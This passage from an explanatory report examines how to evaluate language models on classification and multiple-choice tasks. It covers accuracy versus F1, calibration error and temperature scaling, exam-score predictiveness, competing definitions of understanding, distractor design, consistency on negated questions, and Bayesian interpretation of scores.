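Ordinary accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by ignoring a rare label. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models find the 53 articles about conflict among 322 BBC news articles. Qwen3.8-27B labelled 15 articles as conflict, 6 of them correctly, and missed the other 47. Its accuracy was still 83%, slightly below the 84% it would have scored by labelling every article "not conflict".

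On the conflict label, Qwen had an F1 score of 0.18 and Jev had 0.32, while ConfliBERT, a classifier fine-tuned for texts about conflict, had 0.68. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. On the Chinese emotion texts, Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini had the highest accuracy (61.9%), but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest macro-F1.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Testers usually sort the answers into groups with similar probabilities and calculate the expected calibration error:

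ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |accuracy in g − average probability in g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a probability of 0.9 each and gets 48 right, and gives another 40 a probability of 0.6 each and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first group, which is off by 0.1, and 0.6 in the second, which matches the probability it gave. The ECE is therefore (60/100) × 0.1 = 0.06.

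The evidence for Jev's calibration, which TypeSafe AI advertises, is mixed. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) over the social-science tasks was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models, which had to state their confidence in words. The other three, all from Anthropic, had lower medians than Jev, and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest, at 0.066.

These figures use the confidence that Jev reports, which is not its probability for the chosen label. According to He and colleagues, the documented formula is

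confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of options. This has the same form as the correction for guessing. With two options, a probability of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.8, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear too cautious. For an overconfident model, the conversion could make the error look smaller.

Denney and DiGiuseppe found that when they asked each question once, Jev had a lower calibration error than GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks where the models read a text. Jev's error was lower than Qwen3.8-27B's on some tasks and higher on others. Luna's probabilities were often extreme. When the models were given the names of two political parties and asked which was further to the right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's.

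Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to the next. On the empathy task, Jev reported confidence of at least 0.9 for 78% of items but got only 38% of those right. Its calibration was best on a task about features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be unusually bad. They recommend checking confidence on a small labelled sample for every new kind of label.

Such a sample can also correct much of the error. A common method divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.27. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments, a temperature fitted on 400 labelled texts reduced Jev's ECE from 0.206 to 0.048.

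A low ECE alone doesn't make probabilities useful. If 60% of messages are complaints, a model that gives every message a 0.6 probability of being a complaint is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the messages apart. A manufacturer deciding which answers a person should check also needs correct answers to receive higher probabilities than wrong ones.

Jev's confidence was useful in this way on most of the social-science tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answer when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This cost 56% as much as using Gemini for every text, and the median accuracy was 67.4% instead of 67.8%.

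A model can also choose well and still return probabilities that are unusable for some purposes. One of the 24 papers turned the probabilities for 150 possible requests into a short list of candidates that should contain the right one at least 99% of the time. Jev picked the right request 92.6% of the time, but it rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in 1.8% of the calibration examples the right request got a probability of zero. To meet the 99% requirement, the method had to include all 150 requests in every list. The paper's measure counts lists with a single candidate, so Jev scored 0.

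### Do exam scores predict classification scores?

A buyer who can't test every model on their own texts might choose the one with the best score on a general exam such as MMLU. There is little published evidence on whether that works. In an older comparison by Hong and colleagues, GPT-3 beat a small encoder on exams but lost to it on classification. This gives some reason for doubt, but the comparison covered only a few systems.

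MMLU scores correlate with other measures of a model's general quality. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) compares them with how well 80 models compress new technical texts. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. The rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and compressed size was −0.884, so models that compressed better usually scored higher. Scores on labelling tasks would probably also rise with MMLU scores across models of very different quality, but that trend would be little help in predicting which of two similar models labels text better.

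Even different parts of MMLU don't rank models identically. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects, based on the answers of 1,000 models. But the top 50 models by total score leave out 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

The best model also varies between classification tasks. In Ibrahim and Zaki's results, each of seven models had the highest score on at least one of the 18 tasks. Some of these leads were small enough to be luck, but no ranking by a single exam score could put all seven first. A convincing test of whether exam scores predict labelling performance would compare many models of similar quality on both an exam and a range of labelling tasks. Until someone does this, testing models on a few hundred labelled texts from the actual job is a safer way to choose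 one than relying on exam scores.

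## What does choosing correctly show about understanding?

A firm that only needs its comments sorted can judge a model by its error rate. Saying that the model understood the comments is a larger claim. People who agree about a model's score often disagree about whether it understood the comments, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

### Three meanings of "understanding"

On one view, understanding links words to something outside language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe meaning as a relation

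M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use those expressions to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use e to convey i, and understanding e means recovering i. A system that learns only by predicting text sees the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can teach it the relation.

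Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one islander answers the other and eventually takes his place in the conversation. It manages small talk well. But when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, the model generated, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on text would fail here. But they have usually also been trained on human feedback, and often on images, so they aren't quite the kind of system the argument is about.

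The octopus could do well on a written multiple-choice test, because the options are text too. On this view, a correct choice shows skill with the forms of language but doesn't show whether the model connects them to anything. Pictures or objects would be more informative options. Bender and Koller say the octopus couldn't pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical alternatives, which is itself a multiple-choice question. A correct answer would show part of the connection between words and what they mean, though recognising a coconut requires much less than understanding why someone is asking for one.

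Other researchers define understanding by performance alone. For Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, a subject is a set of questions, including their natural rewordings, with a probability for each. Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and a ridiculous answer gets 0. A person or program understands the subject if

average score ≥ PG and P(score = 0) ≤ RID

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very low limit on ridiculous answers, such as 0.001. "I don't know" can score well or badly, depending on the question.

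By this definition, multiple choice could show understanding, but an ordinary exam is poorly suited to it. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 0.7 on average. The usual scoring gives every wrong option 0, so it doesn't distinguish a nearly right answer from a ridiculous one unless someone grades the distractors. Checking the limit on ridiculous answers also takes many questions. To be 95% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 answers is ridiculous, a tester needs to find none in about 3,000 randomly chosen questions, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations, because a good explanation implies the answers to many similar questions. They judged that the language models of 2024 met their standard only in narrow subjects such as capital cities.

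In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) treats understanding as both a mental and a social process. A reader combines knowledge of language and of the world into a situation model, a representation of what the text describes. In conversation, people also keep track of what they both know, ask for clarification and show that they have followed. Linguists call this conversational grounding. Someone who claims to have understood can also be asked for reasons and held responsible for the answer.

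A correct choice can be a sign of a good situation model. It can't show conversational grounding, because the model can't ask what the question means and nobody can challenge its answer. Schlangen notes that the large general benchmarks of the time all used language with little interaction and little shared context. He also doubts that a system can take responsibility for an answer without people backing it, and a higher score can't resolve that doubt.

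Researchers were already divided on these questions before ChatGPT appeared. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language technology researchers in May and June 2022. Among the 327 respondents who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in recent years, 51% of those who took a side agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The share rose to 67% for models that also had access to images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that a text-only test couldn't show it.

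The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. On text-only models, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. About 5% of eligible researchers responded, and Americans were overrepresented, so the overall 51% may be too high for the field.

### What a well-made question can isolate

The best argument for multiple choice as a test of comprehension is that it can force a decision on a single inference. Schlangen discusses the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." Grammar allows "it" to refer to the ball or the table. To choose the table, a reader has to infer that the object that broke was probably the fragile one. Replacing "styrofoam" with "steel" changes the answer to the ball, so a model that always picks the same noun will get one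 version wrong. A free summary of the sentence might not show which object the model took "it" to mean.

Distractors can also show how a reader went wrong. In this invented example, each wrong option matches one misreading:

> My old washing machine leaked at the door. The new one dripped from the hose until the fitter replaced it. I was afraid the drum would go too, but it hasn't.
>
> What is wrong with the new machine now?
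> (A) Nothing (B) The door leaks (C) The hose drips (D) The drum is broken

A reader who chooses B has mixed up the two machines, one who chooses C has missed the repair, and one who chooses D has mistaken a fear for a fact. One wrong answer shows little, because it may be a guess. If a model made 30 errors on a set of such questions by guessing, about 10 would fall on each kind of distractor. If 25 were like C instead, that would suggest the model tends to miss later changes.

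In the example, A is the only option that doesn't name a fault, so a model might choose it as the odd one out. The tester can fix this by writing three more versions of the comment, each making a different option correct. The options alone then give no clue to the answer, as in classification.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, used distractors of this kind to test Jev, the typed decision model. They generated logs of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. All the wrong options came from the log. Of Jev's 145 wrong answers, 134 listed the projects the same person had belonged to at an earlier point, and only 3 confused one person with another. This suggests that Jev missed some of the later updates, though the strength of the evidence depends on how many distractors of each kind were available.

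Yang and colleagues couldn't tell why from the distractors, so they changed the logs. When they left only the target person's entries, Jev answered every question correctly, even after sixteen updates. When they moved those entries into one block at the end but kept everyone else's, Jev scored 64% after sixteen updates. Replacing the other people's entries with essay text of the same length raised this to 99%. Jev could therefore combine the updates, but similar records about other people interfered.

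Even a yes/no question can reveal a specific misreading. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. A "yes" suggests that the model went by what usually happens instead of what the sentence states. In one condition, the model also had to solve arithmetic problems placed between the words. In another, the problems were still there, but the model could ignore them.

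GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to misread implausible sentences more often when they had to do the arithmetic, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy. For the other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, the arithmetic caused such errors even when they didn't have to solve it. People seem to react similarly. Without arithmetic, their accuracy was 2.5 points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and the gap grew to 6.4 points when they had to solve the problems. The human figures come from only 14 people, but they are consistent with earlier research on sentences that are hard to process.

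Classification can require the same kinds of comprehension. To label the invented comment about the two washing machines with the correct current fault, a model has to track which machine the customer means, what happened later and what the customer only feared. But many comments are as simple as "The door leaks", and a program that looks for the word "door" can label them correctly. A high average score on ordinary comments may therefore show little comprehension, much less than the same score would show on comments like the one about the washing machines.

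### Do options change how people read?

One objection to the format comes from research on human readers. *Exploring Task-completion Processes in L2 Reading Assessments* (Liao, 2021) reports that Rupp, Ferne and Choi (2006) found students treated multiple-choice reading tests as problems to solve under time pressure, even when there was no time limit. They often judged how hard the text was, decided whether to start with the text or the questions, and then searched for key words. Cohen and Upton (2007) also found that students focused on getting each answer right and used the form of the test to help them choose. If reading normally means following a text from beginning to end, such a test partly measures something other than normal reading.

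Pressley and colleagues (1990) found that students reread the text more when they had to write short answers. But Gordon and Hanauer (1995) found that the options in multiple-choice questions could deepen comprehension by giving readers new information to relate to the text. The same options can therefore help some readers think about the passage while letting others avoid reading it.

Liao had sixteen learners of English at an American college answer the same twenty questions in both formats, about a month apart. The learners described building a general understanding of the texts and connecting them with what they already knew, but the format influenced how they arrived at their answers. Such accounts can show that people use different strategies, but sixteen people's recollections of their own reading can't show how common each strategy is or how much it changes scores.

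*On the Construct Validity of Multiple-Choice Items for Reading Comprehension* (1990) tested 590 third-graders at 12 Dutch schools. The children took 32 tests of verbal abilities and one of four reading tests, with either multiple-choice or open questions. Both kinds of reading question drew on the same measured abilities. This result about scores is compatible with the findings on strategies, since children may approach the two formats differently while better readers still score higher on both.

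These results may not apply to language models. The Dutch study supports treating the formats as interchangeable for children whose abilities develop together, but training can improve a model's multiple-choice performance without improving its answers to open questions, as happened with GLM4.

### When people's exams are given to models

A teacher can't ask every possible question about a concept, so an exam includes questions that reveal the usual misunderstandings. A pupil who answers these correctly probably understands the concept, because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of ways.

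In 2025 researchers argued that a human exam is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise the model may answer every question on a well-designed exam correctly and still fail on others that any person who passed would find easy. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. Their experiments covered literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models usually defined a concept correctly but often failed to recognise examples of it, produce one or edit a text to fit it. One model explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

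People can also recite a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition followed by a mistake isn't necessarily inhuman. The rhyme is a better example of an inhuman failure, because the model stated the rule correctly, broke it, and could then identify the mistake. The experiments tested the models of the time, and the rate of such failures may have changed since. The argument about exams doesn't depend on that rate, because a tester needs evidence about how models fail before relying on questions written for people.

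Treating a model's score on a medical licensing exam as evidence of clinical ability assumes that the model applies knowledge instead of recalling answers, that it answers consistently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and that it detects when none of the options is right. In 2025 researchers tested these assumptions by altering questions from five medical benchmarks, and none of the three held up across the eight models. Large models were less affected by the changes than small ones, which were more prone to memorisation, but all the models often failed when no option was correct.

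A more direct test of whether models resemble human test takers is to compare their answers question by question. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, did this with 18 open models on 549 questions from American school tests and 504 from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They averaged each model's letter probabilities over four orders of the options, then adjusted the temperature to best match the spread of human answers.

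If the same questions were hard for models and people, models would give the right answer less probability on questions that more people got wrong. This was true to some extent on the easiest Cambridge texts, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. The correlations were weaker on most other sets, and on some fourth-grade history questions, certain models were more confident when the question was harder for children.

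The models were also poor at predicting which wrong answers would tempt people. Säuberli and colleagues compared them with a baseline that gave the right answer a fixed probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong answers. Only a few very large models clearly beat this baseline, and only on the easiest Cambridge texts. These are best-case results, because the researchers had adjusted the temperatures on the same answers they used for the comparison.

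A model may avoid a distractor because it reads more accurately than the pupils. But a distractor that exposes a common human misunderstanding may reveal nothing about the model's own weaknesses, and a score at the level of a good pupil doesn't show that the model has that pupil's strengths. Emura and Sugawara's sentences show that some model errors do resemble human ones, so testers need to check the resemblance for each kind of mistake.

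### Choosing and producing

People can usually follow an expert's explanation more easily than they could write it. West and colleagues (2023), whom Leyton-Brown and Shoham cite, distinguished producing expert output from understanding it, and argued that models may differ from people in this respect. A model might write a convincing paragraph and then choose the wrong answer to a question about it.

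In more recent results, models often score much lower without answer options, but in the audio comprehension test they sometimes gave a good answer in their own words and then chose a wrong option. The model that recognised its own bad rhyme could not produce a good one.

Multiple-choice answers and written explanations each give limited evidence about understanding. Someone who reads French well may write it badly, so poor writing is weak evidence of poor comprehension. A model may also reach a correct choice by elimination. A correct choice together with a correct explanation is therefore better evidence that a model understands a passage than either one alone. The choice is enough to show that the model can recognise which of several descriptions fits the passage.

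### What one-pass models can't decide

Yang and colleagues compared their question about a person's final projects with an easier one about what the person did on a given day, which requires finding only one entry. Jev returns its probabilities from a single pass through the text, without writing out any steps. It always answered the easier question correctly, even in logs of 20,000 tokens, but had trouble with the question about final projects once the answer depended on two or more updates. After sixteen updates, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%.

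They also added a one-line summary of the person's membership to some logs. With a correct summary, Jev always found the final state. With one that left out the last update, it chose the outdated state in 61 to 100% of the items that offered it, even though the log contradicted the summary. The table gives results for logs of up to 8,000 tokens, including a question on whether a summary was correct:

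| Task | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, one pass | Qwen3.8-27B, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on one day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Final state after two or more updates | 84% | 77% | 96% |
| Outdated summaries recognised as wrong | 70% | 74% | 95% |

The two Qwen columns come from the same model, so asking whether Qwen "understands" such a log makes little sense without specifying whether it may write out its reasoning. A wrong choice in one pass shows that the model couldn't reach the answer that way, but it may still work it out in steps.

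The same difference appeared on real decision tasks. Yang and colleagues removed items whose labels seemed unreliable and kept only those that Qwen usually answered correctly after reasoning, which left 738. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the items that Qwen could solve in one pass, but only 74% of the other 92. Qwen's high score isn't a fair standard for Jev, because the items were selected using Qwen's answers. Comparing Jev's scores on the two groups is more informative, although the items that Qwen missed in one pass may also be harder in other ways.

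Jev's confidence helped identify some of these errors. On the final-state questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.83, but this fell to 0.53, close to chance, when a stale summary caused the errors. On Leyton-Brown and Shoham's account, understanding includes admitting ignorance. Yang and colleagues gave Jev an option to do this by passing a question to a stronger model, but on the real tasks it chose that option for only 3 of its 40 errors.

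*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on a wider range of decisions. Across 87 tasks that didn't involve a sequence of actions, Jev scored 72.6%. The fast language model GPT-6 Luna scored 71.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, scored 81.1%. The best decision models came closest to the best language models on tasks such as filtering, ranking and dialogue, and were further behind on knowledge and forecasting.

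Models that chose single steps well could still fail at long tasks, such as shopping on a website or fixing a program. On recorded steps from such tasks, Jev, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B each chose correctly 67.8% of the time. When models had to carry out whole tasks, the most successful, Gemma-4-31B, completed 32.9%, and four small decision models completed at most 3.1%.

A model can have a low completion rate without any special failure of understanding. If a task needed ten correct decisions in a row and the model got each one right with probability 0.678, it would complete the task only about 2% of the time (0.678¹⁰). This is a rough guide, because real tasks sometimes let a model recover from an error and their steps aren't equally hard. But it shows how a model can score respectably on separate choices and still almost always fail at a task made up of them.

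### Do answers to linked questions agree?

A model that understands a statement should also give a compatible answer about its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For every label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct. If s is the probability of "yes" to the first question and n the probability of "yes" to the second, then

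s + n = 1

and the values of s for the three labels should also add up to 1. Testers can check both rules without knowing the right label. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they obtained either from the first token of its answer or by having it write them out:

| 480 pairs of questions | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of s + n from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
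| "No" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |

Jev was the most consistent, though its average error was about five times what random variation between identical calls would produce. Its errors were largest where it was least certain. They also accumulated when there were more than two possibilities, and its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. This problem doesn't show up in an ordinary multiple-choice question, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

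Misunderstanding the word "not" is unlikely to be the main cause of Qwen's inconsistent results. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", naming the other two labels, Qwen's first-token answers gave that statement even less probability on average. The two ways of reading Qwen's probabilities also failed in opposite directions, with one producing too many "no" answers and the other too many "yes" answers. Much of the inconsistency apparently comes from the method of reading the answer.

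Consistency alone doesn't show understanding either. A program could satisfy both rules without reading the text by giving every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds. People, though, often break the second rule. When they judge three or more possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1, as Jev's do. Consistent answers to linked questions are therefore useful evidence only if the model also answers them accurately. In Li and colleagues' test, the label with the highest separate probability matched the reference label for 63.8% of the texts with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's first-token answers.

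### From a score to understanding

How much a correct choice should increase someone's belief that a model understands depends on how often a model that doesn't understand would make the same choice. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(correct | understands) / P(correct | does not understand)

Suppose a model that understands would answer a question correctly 95% of the time. It would then be 3.8 times as likely to answer correctly as a model guessing blindly among four options (0.95 / 0.25). But GPT-5.6 could answer 51.5% of a set of legal exam questions correctly from the options alone. The model that understands would be only about 1.8 times as likely to answer correctly as a model that does this (0.95 / 0.515).

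Contrasting versions of a text give much stronger evidence. Suppose two versions have the same question and options but different correct answers, as with the washing-machine comment. A model that understands the text would get both right about 90% of the time (0.95²), and a guesser would do so 1/16 of the time, a ratio of about 14. A model that ignores the text and always makes the same choice would never get both right. The design of the questions therefore matters more than whether the answers come from a list.

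The step from a good score to "the model understands" needs several assumptions, and the experiments don't support them equally:

1. A model that didn't understand would score much lower. This is reasonable for contrasting versions with fixed options, but not for exams whose options give away many answers.
2. The model would also do well on reworded and logically linked questions. Jev comes fairly close for a statement and its negation. The altered medical questions count against assuming this in general, especially for small models.
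3. The questions cover the mistakes that this model tends to make. The Potemkin experiments and the comparison with human answer patterns undermine this for exams written for people, although some misreadings of implausible sentences do look human.
4. The ability carries over to whatever else "understands" is supposed to promise, such as explaining a text or acting on it over many steps. The losses without options and the low completion rates on long tasks count against taking this for granted.

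Even if all four held, they would mainly show understanding in the sense of reliable performance. A tester would also need questions about objects, images or events to claim that a model links words to the world, and Bender and Koller would still ask whether it recovers what a speaker intends. Someone would have to converse with the model and challenge its answers before claiming that it takes part in conversation as Schlangen describes.

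A narrower claim is easier to support. If a model chooses correctly across many sets of comments like the one about the two washing machines, including reworded ones, the manufacturer can reasonably conclude that the model keeps track of which machine has a fault and whether anyone has repaired it. That is part of reading comprehension, and people can agree on it without first agreeing on what understanding is.
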